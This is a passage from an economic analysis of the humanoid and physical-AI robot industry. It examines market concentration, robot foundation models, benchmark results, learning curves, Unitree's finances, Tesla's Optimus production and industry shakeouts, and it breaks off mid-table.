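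According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman concludes that sunk costs are seldom high enough to make manufacturing highly concentrated, though they are in some services such as rail and cable. This is a fair objection to assuming that only a few companies will make robots. But the chemicals in his study were standard products, so the results apply less to markets where research makes one company's product clearly better than another's.

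Robots probably combine both kinds of cost. Control software resembles a newspaper, because a company can train a model once and copy it to a million machines for very little. Better hands, motors and batteries are more like restaurant food, because they add to the cost of every robot. If buyers choose robots for their software, a few companies could continue to dominate even a very large market. If hardware matters more, makers of cheap and expensive robots could both survive. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find economies of scale in large AI models that may lead to greater concentration. They focus on language models, so the result applies to robots only to the extent that makers must pay for similarly expensive training.

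### What to measure in physical AI

Using these models to estimate how many firms physical AI can support requires four quantities. The first is the hardest to get from published forecasts, because they usually combine products that may not compete with one another.

| Quantity | Effect on the number of firms | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each separate market | A larger market usually holds more firms | Buyers' spending on products they could substitute for one another |
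| Fixed cost per firm | Higher costs mean fewer but larger firms | Yearly spending on research, model training and factories |
| How far spending buys quality | A strong effect can cap the number in a market of any size | Whether the biggest spenders gain share, and whether better quality raises the cost of each robot |
| How alike the products are | More similar products mean fewer firms | Whether buyers switch when a rival cuts its price, and whether margins fall as rivals enter |

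The formula applies to each market separately, so the number of markets matters. With F at $1 billion, a single $500 billion market holds 22 firms, but five unrelated $100 billion markets hold ten each, or 50 in total. The total of 50 assumes that a company must pay the full fixed cost again in each market, which may be false if one robot or model can serve several.

Today's humanoid market, with sales of about $1.5 billion a year, could support ten identical makers only if each had fixed costs of no more than roughly $15 million a year. That would pay for 100 engineers at $150,000 each, with nothing left for factories or model training. Counterpoint's figures imply that at least ten makers already exist, so many of them probably depend on investors to cover the rest of their fixed costs.

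Estimating the number of firms from margins gives a different result. In the quantity model with N firms, each firm's margin is 1/N of the price, so Unitree's gross margin of about 60 per cent would mean fewer than two firms. Gross margin only roughly matches the margin in the model, but the gap is large. Buyers may see Unitree's robots as quite different from others, or its costs may be much lower than its rivals'. If neither advantage lasts, competition will probably reduce that margin, and each maker will need more sales to cover the same fixed costs.

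## Judging whether one robot or one model can do many jobs

If one robot can pack boxes, stock shelves and make beds, its maker competes for customers in all three trades, and physical AI starts to look like one large market. If each trade needs its own machine, there are many markets, each with its own leaders. Even then, the software could be a single market, because one model may be able to run many kinds of machine.

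### How sharing a model changes the number of firms

Suppose buyers in each of five trades spend $100 billion a year on robots, and a maker serving one trade has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, with $800 million going to a robot foundation model and $200 million to adapting it to the trade. A robot foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data to control robots across many tasks, and often many robot bodies. The square-root formula's results depend heavily on how many trades one model can serve and who pays for it.

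| Arrangement | Firms across the five trades | Average revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Each trade needs its own model | 50 | $10 billion |
| Each firm builds one model and sells in all five trades | 16 | $31 billion |
| Makers specialise in one trade and rent a general model | 110 | $4.5 billion |

A firm that sells in all five trades pays for one model and five adaptations, or $1.8 billion in total. Five specialists that each built their own model would pay $5 billion in total, or $1 billion each. With 16 firms in a trade, each earns about $390 million there before fixed costs, so a specialist that had to build its own model couldn't survive.

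Specialists can survive if they rent a model and the supplier charges per robot instead of a large flat fee, because they then only have to cover the $200 million for adaptation. But they would average less than half of the $10 billion threshold, and the model suppliers might be the only large companies.

A general model could therefore lead to 16 large companies or to hardly any. The number also falls if rivals keep raising their spending. If a competitive model cost $20 billion a year, only four firms could afford to build one and sell in all five trades. Having more separate markets doesn't always produce more large companies either. If the same $500 billion came from 20 equal trades, each with its own $1 billion fixed cost, there would be 100 firms with $5 billion each, none of them large.

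### How a robot model learns a job

Most current robot models follow a method that Google introduced with RT-2 in July 2023. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls it robotics' "GPT-3 moment", after the language model that first handled a wide variety of tasks without separate training for each. The method has four steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has already learned to connect images and words, so it can recognise a mug and interpret an instruction to pick it up.
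2. They gather recordings of robots at work. Each recording matches the camera images and the instruction with the robot's movements.
3. They train the model to produce the right movement from the images and the instruction. RT-2's output was a series of numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper.
4. To adapt the model to a new machine or job, they record demonstrations on that machine, train the model further and test it. The failures show them what to record next.

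Google used 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2, according to Williams (2026), *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second, too slow for many jobs that need quick hand movements. Newer designs often add a smaller, faster model for movement. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 from an open Google language model with 4 billion parameters and an 860-million-parameter model that generates motions.

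Robot models mainly lack recordings of robot movements to learn from. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but there was no similar collection for robots. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Bessemer Predicts* (2026) estimates that the world has roughly 300,000 hours of data on robots handling objects, compared with about a billion hours of internet video.

The most direct way to get more data is remote operation, in which a person guides the robot through a task. The data fit the robot's body exactly but accumulate slowly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, cites the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg's point that eight hours of this tedious work yields only eight hours of data.

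Recordings of people are much easier to collect than robot data. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, adds about 35 minutes of human activity to its Index dataset every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. That is about 50,000 hours a day, so Figure matches Bessemer's estimate for all robot data in six days. But an hour of human recordings isn't equivalent to an hour of robot data, because a robot's hand differs from a person's and ordinary video doesn't record how hard someone squeezes.

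Simulation lets a robot practise without breaking anything. Bessemer finds that skills learned this way transfer well for walking but less well for handling objects, since simulators still model fabric, liquids and soft materials poorly. Robots in use supply data from real customers, including unusual situations that nobody anticipated, but a company has to deploy useful robots before it can collect much of this data.

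### Tests in unfamiliar homes and on new machines

In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its humanoids had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels in places where the company had collected no data. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent for robots with an otherwise identical model that hadn't trained on Index.

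The trials gave no partial credit. To pass the tidying task, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and it failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials in total, and says no test task made up more than 1.9 per cent of the Index data. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from recordings of people doing other things.

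There are two reasons to be cautious about the sixfold gain. Figure had already trained the robots on these three tasks in other places, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new jobs. The comparison model also started from scratch, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from one that already connected images and words. A model with that more usual starting point might have done better than 9 per cent, which would make Index's advantage over rivals' methods smaller.

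Figure's 44 per cent failure rate is also far higher than customers need. Bessemer puts the threshold for commercial use at 99.9 per cent reliability, so Figure would have to cut its failure rate to 0.1 per cent, a reduction by a factor of more than 400.

Physical Intelligence has better evidence of transfer between jobs and bodies. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model performed as well as models the company had adapted to individual tasks. The model also folded laundry with two industrial arms, although all of its laundry training had come from much smaller, hobby-grade machines, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). It had practised other tasks on the industrial arms. ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills* reports that it folded about as well as people with hundreds of hours of experience operating robots remotely.

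The specialists in this comparison were other models running on the same kind of arm, so a general model that matches them shows only that developers can share software between tasks. The number of hardware markets depends on something the comparison didn't test, which is whether two arms and a general model can fold shirts more cheaply than a machine built for a commercial laundry.

Physical Intelligence started selling access to its models in October 2026. Customers upload their own recordings, adapt a model and run it over the internet. The examples in the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) include a wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah and a two-armed robot that smooths the rough edges of its own parts. Almond, which makes the two-armed robot, got its model after four days of repeated training and testing.

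This looks a lot like specialised makers renting a general model. Physical Intelligence expects construction, surgery and warehouse automation each to need "an entire company", even if they share a model. In April, Bessemer predicted that robot models wouldn't be general enough to succeed as separate products until 2028 or later. The October launch came sooner, but Physical Intelligence still had no revenue that month (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*), so Bessemer may still be right about when such models will make money.

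### Whether data keep the leader ahead

In VerWey's feedback loop, robots in use supply the data that improve later ones. The loop would protect a leader only if data from one task help with others, adding more data keeps producing improvements that buyers will pay for, and rivals can't get equally good data elsewhere.

Figure and Physical Intelligence both provide evidence that data from one task can help with others, at least when the tasks involve hands and household objects, but it is less clear how far this extends. Dexory, a British company, has warehouse robots that scan racks up to 60 feet high, and Lichtenberg reports its claim to have data "that no one else has". Those scans may be very valuable for tracking stock, but they can't teach a robot much about folding towels. Dexory could therefore have a strong position in one trade and no advantage in another, which would support many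 leaders rather than one.

Measured scaling results are encouraging for companies with a lot of data. *EgoScale*, a February 2026 paper cited by Bessemer, found that robot performance improves predictably as training data grows, and Figure reports a similar pattern for Index. But predictable gains can still become steadily more expensive. Language model developers, for example, generally have to multiply their data, rather than add a fixed amount, to get the same improvement again.

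The robot arm from the cost comparison shows how this could affect competition. If ten times as much data halves the number of failures, and failures determine how much help a robot needs, a leader with ten times a small rival's data needs half as much help. When the rival's arm needs six hours of help a day, the leader's needs three, and its work costs $15 less per worker-hour than the rival's. When the rival's arm needs only one hour, the leader's needs half an hour, and the difference falls to $2.50. A rival with slightly cheaper hardware can then compete, even though the leader still has ten times the data. The advantage would last longer where a failure can kill someone, as in driving or surgery, because customers will pay much more to eliminate the last few errors.

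Rivals can also get good models and data without a large fleet of robots. Physical Intelligence released the code and trained weights of its first general model, π0, in February 2025. Multiverse Computing shrank the later π0.5 by 60 per cent so that it runs on a small onboard computer. The smaller version scored 30.8 per cent on one benchmark, compared with 20.5 per cent for the original, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Bessemer reports that Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video, then needed 62 hours of robot data to reach 80 per cent success at picking up and placing objects.

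Bessemer expects open releases to make model designs a commodity while data and experience with customers stay private. That seems plausible, but Figure gets its 50,000 hours of data a day by recording people rather than by selling robots, so a rich latecomer could do the same. Bessemer estimates that the industry will spend more than $3 billion on robot data over two years, which is about as much per year as the world now spends on humanoids.

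Money could therefore be a bigger barrier than a head start in sales. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion in computing power to training its models. Over five years, that would be $700 million a year, before the company pays for data, factories or engineers. Few start-ups can afford this. Bessemer, which invests in robotics firms, concludes that robotics won't be a market "where 50 companies win".

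So far, no one has held the lead in robot models for long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks models by their results on shared benchmarks, and nine of its top ten came out in the previous three months. The top two are general language models, and neither came from a robot maker.

### General AI models as robot controllers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already fund very large models that write, code and analyse images. If the same models could control robots well, these companies could enter robotics at little extra cost, and firms that build models only for robots would have to compete with them.

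Anthropic's robot-dog experiment gave an early indication that this might happen. In the original 2025 version, one team of employees had Claude's help and another did not. In the later version, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered a prompt and approved commands (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026). On the four tasks that both teams had completed, which included connecting to the dog's sensors, Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes on average. The team with Claude's help had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361.

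Claude got the robot dog into position and knocked the beach ball towards the start, but it didn't make the constant small corrections that people make when they steer by hand. The experiment mostly tested programming, since the dog came with its own software for walking and balance. But Ilie and colleagues point out that Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics, and that the progress came from general scaling.

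Newer models can do more than programming. Williams explains that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to another system. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot, in which Astra succeeded 90 per cent of the time at a difficult object-selection task, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose from a fixed menu of movements, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time on an easier version of the task.

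The robotics company XDOF ran a broader test of 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 per cent and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models' control of a simulated Unitree humanoid on ten tasks, after five practice attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes were in the dishwasher rack at the end of 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

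新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulation in which general models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and judging space, but lost to one of them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

Speed and cost are bigger obstacles than these scores suggest. Playground finds that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark that uses real robots, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees. Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best model would complete nine in ten within a year, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter.

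Even under the fast projection, the model alone would cost eight times as much as a worker, who at $30 an hour costs $1.50 for the same three minutes. Playground's figures assume that costs fall only because the model fails less often, so cheaper computing could narrow the gap further. But three months is a short period to extrapolate from.

Of the researchers Williams quotes, Chong Zhang thinks a single large model could handle both reasoning and movement, but Zeyu Shen thinks Astra is too slow and reacts too poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also too big to run on board a robot, so the robot would probably need a smaller model in case its connection failed.

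Dividing the work between the two kinds of model seems more likely for now. Candelon and Asséo describe how Figure's system already works in layers: one reasons and plans, one turns perception into actions such as grasping, and one keeps the robot balanced. General AI models could take over the planning, and also write code and generate training data for the faster layers, without controlling every movement.

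Competition depends partly on how much AI companies must spend to make their models good at controlling robots. Anthropic's experience suggests that general models gain some of this skill as they improve, without robot-specific training. However, Playground finds that GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its coding ability would predict, and believes that the leading laboratories have started training their models specifically for robots. The benchmark results can't confirm this. If it is true, the laboratories are also paying for robot data and training, although their existing models still give them a large head start.

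The Financial Times has reported that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are also moving into robot models, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If half a dozen general models are good enough, a small robot maker could choose among them and compete on intelligence without its own fleet.

### Specialised machines and humanoids

Specialised robots have a far better commercial record than general-purpose ones. Colossus, in a guide for investors with figures up to 2024, finds that only industrial arms and robot vacuums had sold widely. Bosch and Amazon both tried home robots with many functions at around $1,000, and neither became very popular. The Roomba vacuum sold a million units within two years of its 2002 launch. It did one job, moved more or less at random and cost $199, less than a tenth of the price of competing machines.

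Specialising in one job doesn't guarantee commercial success. HelpMate began renting delivery robots to hospitals in 1991, and six years later it had only about 100 robots and $4.5 million in revenue. Later firms have used much the same design without broad success, because blocked corridors and crowded lifts make even a simple delivery job hard to automate.

Even a successful specialised market may have few large sellers. Colossus puts the combined share of industrial arms held by ABB, Fanuc, KUKA and Yaskawa at 75 per cent. The International Federation of Robotics values annual installations at $16.7 billion. If the four companies had 75 per cent of that, they would average only about $3 billion each a year from arms.

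Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, makes a broader argument for specialisation. His company Atoms automates whole operations in food production, mining and industrial vehicles. In *a16z史上最大投资！All in Uber创始人，下注工业AI“从比特到原子”*, 张 explains that Kalanick thinks of industrial AI as a combination of software, sensors and robots that can run an entire sector. Atoms already uses robots to make meals for $6 to $8 each, and its system includes the buildings and delivery as well as the cooking. Atoms can change the pan to suit the robot, so a restaurant chain that buys such a system doesn't need a robot with hands that can hold any pan.

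If Kalanick is right, knowledge of a trade matters more than general dexterity, and different companies will lead in food and mining. But Atoms is trying to lead in three trades at once. If it succeeds, three separate markets will add only one company to the count of large firms.

Candelon and Asséo also expect robots to spread from factories to warehouses, then shops and hospitals, and finally homes. They estimate that assembly-line handling will be widespread within three years, shelf-stocking and customer service within five, and general help at home in 10 to 15. That order favours specialists, but one company could also win each setting in turn with successive versions of the same robot. AgiBot already has robots in factories and supermarkets. Asséo helps to commercialise AgiBot's products in Europe and so has an interest in its success.

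The argument for humanoids starts with workplaces and tools, most of which people designed for human bodies. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* quotes Figure's aim of "a single humanoid system" for everyday work in homes and workplaces. A human shape may also make recordings of people more useful for training robots. A design that sells in the millions would spread its development costs over many more machines than a robot built for a single trade.

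A general robot's main economic advantage is that it can stay busy. It could position parts, weld them and then inspect the joints, while a machine for only one of those jobs would often stand idle. Leaving aside setup and supervision, and assuming there are enough jobs to fill its day, the general robot is cheaper when:

share of the day the specialised machine would be busy < general robot's relative speed ÷ its relative price

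If a general robot costs twice as much as a specialised one and works at half the speed, it is the better choice only for jobs that would keep a specialised machine busy for less than 25 per cent of the day, or six hours. A parcel centre that packs boxes around the clock would do better with packing machines, while a small workshop with an hour each of packing, loading and cleaning a day would do better with the general robot.

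Price may no longer be the main problem, because the average humanoid already costs about as much as an industrial arm, though many humanoids are too small for factory work. Speed and reliability are much further behind. JPMorgan estimates that today's humanoids work at half the speed of a person. If one cost the same as a specialised machine that works as fast as a person, it would win the jobs that take the specialised machine less than 12 hours a day. At 90 per cent of a person's speed, it would win nearly everything except work that runs day and night, and most of the separate hardware markets would merge.

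### What would settle the question

A decisive trial would compare the same general robot with specialised machines in a dozen or more unrelated jobs, in ordinary workplaces, over at least a year. It would count every cost per unit of acceptable work, including setup, repairs and the time people spend helping. None of the tests above did this. If the general robot were cheaper than both the specialised machine and the worker in most of the jobs, the makers of general robots would be competing in one large market. If it were cheaper only in low-volume jobs, makers of specialised machines would keep the high-volume work, which is probably the most profitable.

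The test for a model is how much new data and engineering each additional job needs. Almond's four days are promising, but they covered one task on one machine. If the twentieth trade takes a small fraction of the effort of the first, a few models could serve nearly all robots. If every trade still needs years of its own data to go from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability, different companies could lead in surgery, mining and warehouses, even with a very good general model available.

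## Judging whether manufacturing will leave only a few makers

Even if a few AI models end up running most robots, dozens of companies could still build the machines. That depends partly on how fast a company's cost per robot falls as it makes more of them, and on whether rivals can learn the same lessons without making as many.

### How a learning curve favours the leader

In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by roughly the same percentage each time total past production doubles. This pattern is called a learning curve:

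cost per unit = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

With a learning rate of 20 per cent, a robot that costs $30,000 to make today would cost $24,000 after one doubling of cumulative production and $19,200 after two. After ten doublings it would cost about $3,200, or 11 per cent of today's cost (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107).

Ten doublings would multiply total production by 1,024. IDC has counted about 43,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, so the total would have to reach 44 million. Goldman Sachs' forecast implies about 19 million by the end of 2035, which is nearly nine doublings. If prices fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, today's average of $29,600 would then be a little over $4,000. But Goldman's figures imply a price of $21,200, a fall of less than 4 per cent per doubling. The bank may expect big robots to replace many of today's small ones, or it may expect costs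 to fall much more slowly as production grows. Anyone who expects costs to fall by 20 per cent per doubling should probably expect far less revenue per robot than Goldman does.

The learning curve gives the leader an advantage when each company learns only from its own production. AgiBot had made 15,000 humanoids by June 2026. A rival that had made 1,500 would be 3.3 doublings behind, and at a 20 per cent learning rate its cost per robot would be 2.1 times AgiBot's. AgiBot could then price its robots below the rival's cost and still earn a good margin.

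A big change in the product can wipe out this advantage. Abernathy and Wayne (1974), in *Limits of the Learning Curve*, found that the price of Ford's Model T fell by about 15 per cent with each doubling of output. But Ford had organised its factories so tightly around the Model T that it had to close them for months in 1927 to switch to a new model, and it lost first place to General Motors. Humanoid designs still change about every year, so experience with the current ones may soon be worth little.

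### When know-how spreads to rivals

Companies also learn from one another. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated learning rates of about 20 per cent for memory chips. They found that a firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from one made by another firm. This gives the bigger producer a clear advantage, but a smaller firm can still learn a lot from the combined output of the others.

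If the same ratio held for humanoids, AgiBot's own 15,000 robots plus a third of the other 28,000 would be equivalent to about 24,300. The rival with 1,500 would have the equivalent of about 15,300, and its costs would be only 16 per cent higher than AgiBot's, instead of 110 per cent.

Know-how probably spreads easily in China, because makers buy from many of the same suppliers. Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) quotes an executive in Shenzhen whose company gets more than 90 per cent of its key humanoid parts domestically. When a motor supplier learns to make a better joint for one customer, it can usually sell a similar one to other customers.

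Unitree tries to keep more of this knowledge in-house by developing its own motors, reducers (the gears that turn a motor's speed into force) and hands. But its prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), shows that this protection is weak. By January 2026 the company held only 20 Chinese invention patents, partly because it had preferred to keep its technology secret rather than file for patents, and it warns that it may struggle to stop imitators. Rivals can also hire its research staff, who numbered 184 at the end of 2025, and outside labour firms supply most of the workers who assemble its robots.

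### More than 150 makers

In November 2025 a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, more than half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. She warned of a bubble and said very similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research.

Duplication seems to be a problem. Global Times reports that China has over 400 humanoid models. Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* reports that GGII, a Chinese market-research firm, expects almost 60,000 humanoids to ship worldwide in 2026. Even if Chinese makers sold all of them, the average would be under 150 robots per model. AgiBot and Unitree sell more than half of all humanoids, so many of the other models must sell in tiny numbers.

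GGII expects the price war to continue in 2027, but its forecast for prices is fairly mild.

| Height of humanoid | Average price, 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.2 metres | 20,000 yuan ($3,000) | 18,000 yuan | –10% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 metres | 115,000 yuan ($17,200) | 110,000 yuan | –4% |
| Over 1.6 metres | 268,000 yuan ($40,100) | 234,000 yuan | –13% |

Cumulative production will probably more than double in 2027, so on a 20 per cent learning curve costs would fall faster than any of these prices. 环球网's *宇树科技冲A前夕* describes a much bigger price drop during 2025, from several hundred thousand yuan to under 10,000. It probably compares full-size robots with the smallest new ones, so it is weak evidence of how much the price of any one kind of robot fell.

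At least 29 Chinese robotics companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years*. *一批濒临死亡机器人公司的最后挣扎* (易, 2026) counts nearly 50 companies worldwide in five years, about two-thirds of them in the last two, but that count includes some that are in serious trouble and still open.

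These lists cover robots of every kind. Smorobot, for example, made pool cleaners and ran out of cash because customers paid late. Infore Robotics, which entered liquidation in July 2026, built wheeled machines with arms. Investors had valued it at $500 million within ten months of its founding, yet in 2025 it had revenue of 4.33 million yuan (about $600,000) and lost 67 million yuan. *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (张, 2026) describes Infore's largest known contract, worth nearly 90 million yuan, to automate a light-bulb workshop. Two years after the deadline, the system still hadn't passed its final acceptance test, and a court ordered Infore to return 26.9 million yuan and remove its equipment at its own expense.

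Some humanoid makers have failed too. HK01's *泡沫破裂？* (2026) lists Dataa, which raised over 5 billion yuan and was once valued at 22.3 billion; K-Scale Labs, an American start-up that had $400,000 left when a funding round fell through; and OneStar, which disbanded within six months despite backing from the carmaker Geely. All three ran out of money or direction before they had enough customers, and none seems to have lost to a cheaper rival.

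New investment has kept many other companies open. 易 puts investment in Chinese embodied AI at 93.5 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in the first half of 2026, with 59 per cent going to 20 companies. It fell to 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, and 张 reports that several leading venture investors have made far fewer deals since October. Going public may also be getting harder. In September, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had informally slowed some humanoid listings because of high valuations and doubts about whether sales to government-backed projects would last. However, a leading broker told another outlet that it had received no such instruction.

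GGII expects a first major shakeout in 2027, but it predicts only that more than 15 per cent of humanoid companies will close or be bought within three years. If exactly 15 per cent of 150 makers did so, nearly 130 would remain.

### What Unitree's accounts show

Unitree's revenue grew from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.7 billion in 2025, and the gross margin on its main products rose from 44 to 60 per cent. Its humanoids sold for an average of about 158,000 yuan ($23,000) in 2025. The company makes a profit, which is unusual in this industry.

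Unitree's revenue grew by 333 per cent in 2025, but growth slowed in the first half of 2026. The company's prospectus had forecast an increase of 36 to 45 per cent from a year earlier for that half. Revenue actually rose 48.5 per cent to 1.152 billion yuan, according to ifeng's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026).

Unitree's humanoid shipments almost certainly grew much faster than its revenue. The company earned 46 per cent of its 2025 revenue in the first half of that year. If it also shipped 46 per cent of the year's roughly 5,500 humanoids in that half, it shipped about 2,500. The three research firms put its shipments in the first half of 2026 at between about 5,000 and over 7,000, which would mean growth of between 100 and 180 per cent, or two to nearly four times as fast as revenue.

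Part of the gap arises because revenue covers the whole company, and slow growth in four-legged robots, which were 42 per cent of sales in 2025, would hold down the total. Unitree also blames a larger starting base, cooling excitement about robots and tougher competition. Cheaper robots probably matter as well. If humanoids still brought in 52 per cent of revenue, their average price fell to between 86,000 and 120,000 yuan, depending on whose count is right. Even if their share had risen to two-thirds, the average would be below 2025's. In May, Unitree said the prices of its main products hadn't changed much since the end of 2025, so the fall more likely came from customers choosing smaller models than from price cuts.

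Unitree's third-quarter revenue rose by 70 per cent from a year earlier, to 665 million yuan ($100 million), but its net profit fell by 17 per cent, to 113 million yuan. Gross margin was 50.6 per cent, down from 58.4 per cent in the first quarter. Either lower robot prices or higher chip prices could have cut the margin. 胡 (2026) reports in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* that prices of some humanoid models have been falling across the industry, and the prospectus mentions sharply higher prices for memory and other chips.

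Unitree's research spending more than tripled, to 127 million yuan ($19 million) in the quarter, mainly for AI models and the computing power to train them. If ten equal makers shared today's market, each could afford about $15 million a year in fixed costs, which is less than Unitree spent on research in those three months. This suggests the cost of staying competitive is rising faster than the market, which is consistent with Sutton's theory.

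Unitree can afford this for now. Its August listing in Shanghai raised 5.9 billion yuan, about 30 times the cash its operations generated in the first nine months of the year. The shares, first sold at 150.80 yuan, were trading at 666 yuan in late October, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*. To reach $10 billion in annual revenue, though, the company would have to sell roughly 27 times as much as it is on pace to sell this year.

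Unitree's worries changed between versions of its prospectus. 环球网 notes that a March draft listed first the risk that a technical breakthrough would not arrive, while the version for June's listing review listed slowing growth and unstable profits first. Unitree also named Tesla as a future direct competitor.

### Tesla's million robots a year

Tesla has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, that is designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year. That is about 17 times as many as GGII expects the world to buy in 2026. But Tesla's capacity, output and sales are very different numbers.

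| | Optimus robots |
|---|---|
| Long-term planned capacity of a second plant, in Texas | 10 million a year |
| Designed capacity of the Fremont line | 1 million a year |
| Target for the end of 2026 | over 1,000 a week |
| Output in August 2026 | several hundred a week |
| Shipped to customers | none, planned for 2027 |

The Texas figure comes from *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026), which reports that builders have put up most of the steel frame. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports Musk's estimate that Fremont will take "a year, maybe longer" to reach its full rate. In its quarterly update, Tesla calls the line an "Early Ramp" and gives no output target, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026).

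The weekly figures come from The Information, as summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). At 400 a week, Tesla would be using about 2 per cent of the line's designed capacity. It keeps most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data, and those in its factories do fixed tasks under supervision. The hands break easily, suppliers can't maintain quality at volume, and Tesla plans to sell a different version from the one it is building now.

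The robots that Tesla keeps still give it manufacturing experience, because a learning curve depends on production, not sales. If Fremont ran at full capacity for a year, Tesla would have built more than 20 times as many humanoids as IDC has counted from all makers since the start of 2025. At today's average price, those robots would bring in nearly $30 billion, enough on its own to make Tesla a large company in this market. But Tesla would need buyers for a million robots, and if few people want them, building them to gain experience is an expensive way to cut costs. Other makers are expanding too, including the electric-car maker Xpeng, which plans to start mass production by the end of 2026, according to Chen.

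### Why young industries lose most of their firms

A shakeout is a period when most firms in a young industry leave or merge while output keeps growing. The American car industry, the classic example, had about 270 makers in 1909 and nine in 1941, while output rose from about 124,000 cars a year to nearly 3.8 million. By then General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sold most of the cars.

In *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly* (2002) and earlier work, the economist Steven Klepper explained shakeouts by the fact that research pays off more for larger firms. Suppose a new method of painting cars costs $500,000 to develop and saves $10 per car. A company that makes 100,000 cars a year recovers the money in six months, while one that makes 1,000 would need 50 years. Big firms therefore do more of this research, which lowers their costs and lets them grow further. As the industry's output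 grows, the price falls. Eventually new firms, which start small, can't make a profit and stop entering, and the smallest existing firms leave.

If this is right, firms that entered early should survive longer, because they had more time to grow before prices fell. Klepper found this in the histories of American carmakers. He also found that companies whose founders had experience in related trades, such as bicycles or engines, or at a leading carmaker, lasted longer than others that entered at the same time. Other economists put more weight on a single big invention that only some firms master. For humanoids, that could be a reliable hand or a model that needs almost no help.

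Humanoid makers don't yet fit Klepper's account very well. AgiBot, founded in 2023, has overtaken Unitree, founded in 2016, so starting earlier hasn't guaranteed the lead. Infore failed even though its founder had worked for Fanuc's Chinese arm. Most closures so far came from a lack of sales, whereas in Klepper's theory efficient firms drive out less efficient ones in an established market. That stage may still be ahead, in which case the closures so far could be a small fraction of those to come.

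### Consumer drones and Chinese electric cars

DJI, the leading maker of consumer drones, is a warning for companies that hope to share the robot market. By most estimates it has 70 per cent or more of worldwide sales, which alone adds at least 4,900 points to the HHI. 3D Robotics, an American rival that raised more than $100 million, stopped making its consumer drone in 2016 after DJI repeatedly cut prices. GoPro, the camera company, was second in its price range in 2017 but left the drone business the next year because margins were too low. Rivals could buy many of the same parts in Shenzhen, but this did not keep them in the market. DJI had started early and developed its own flight controls and cameras, and buyers could see the difference in the video.

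Chinese electric cars turned out very differently. The table gives the companies' own results for 2024, when China sold nearly 13 million electric cars, including plug-in hybrids.

| Company | Cars sold | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
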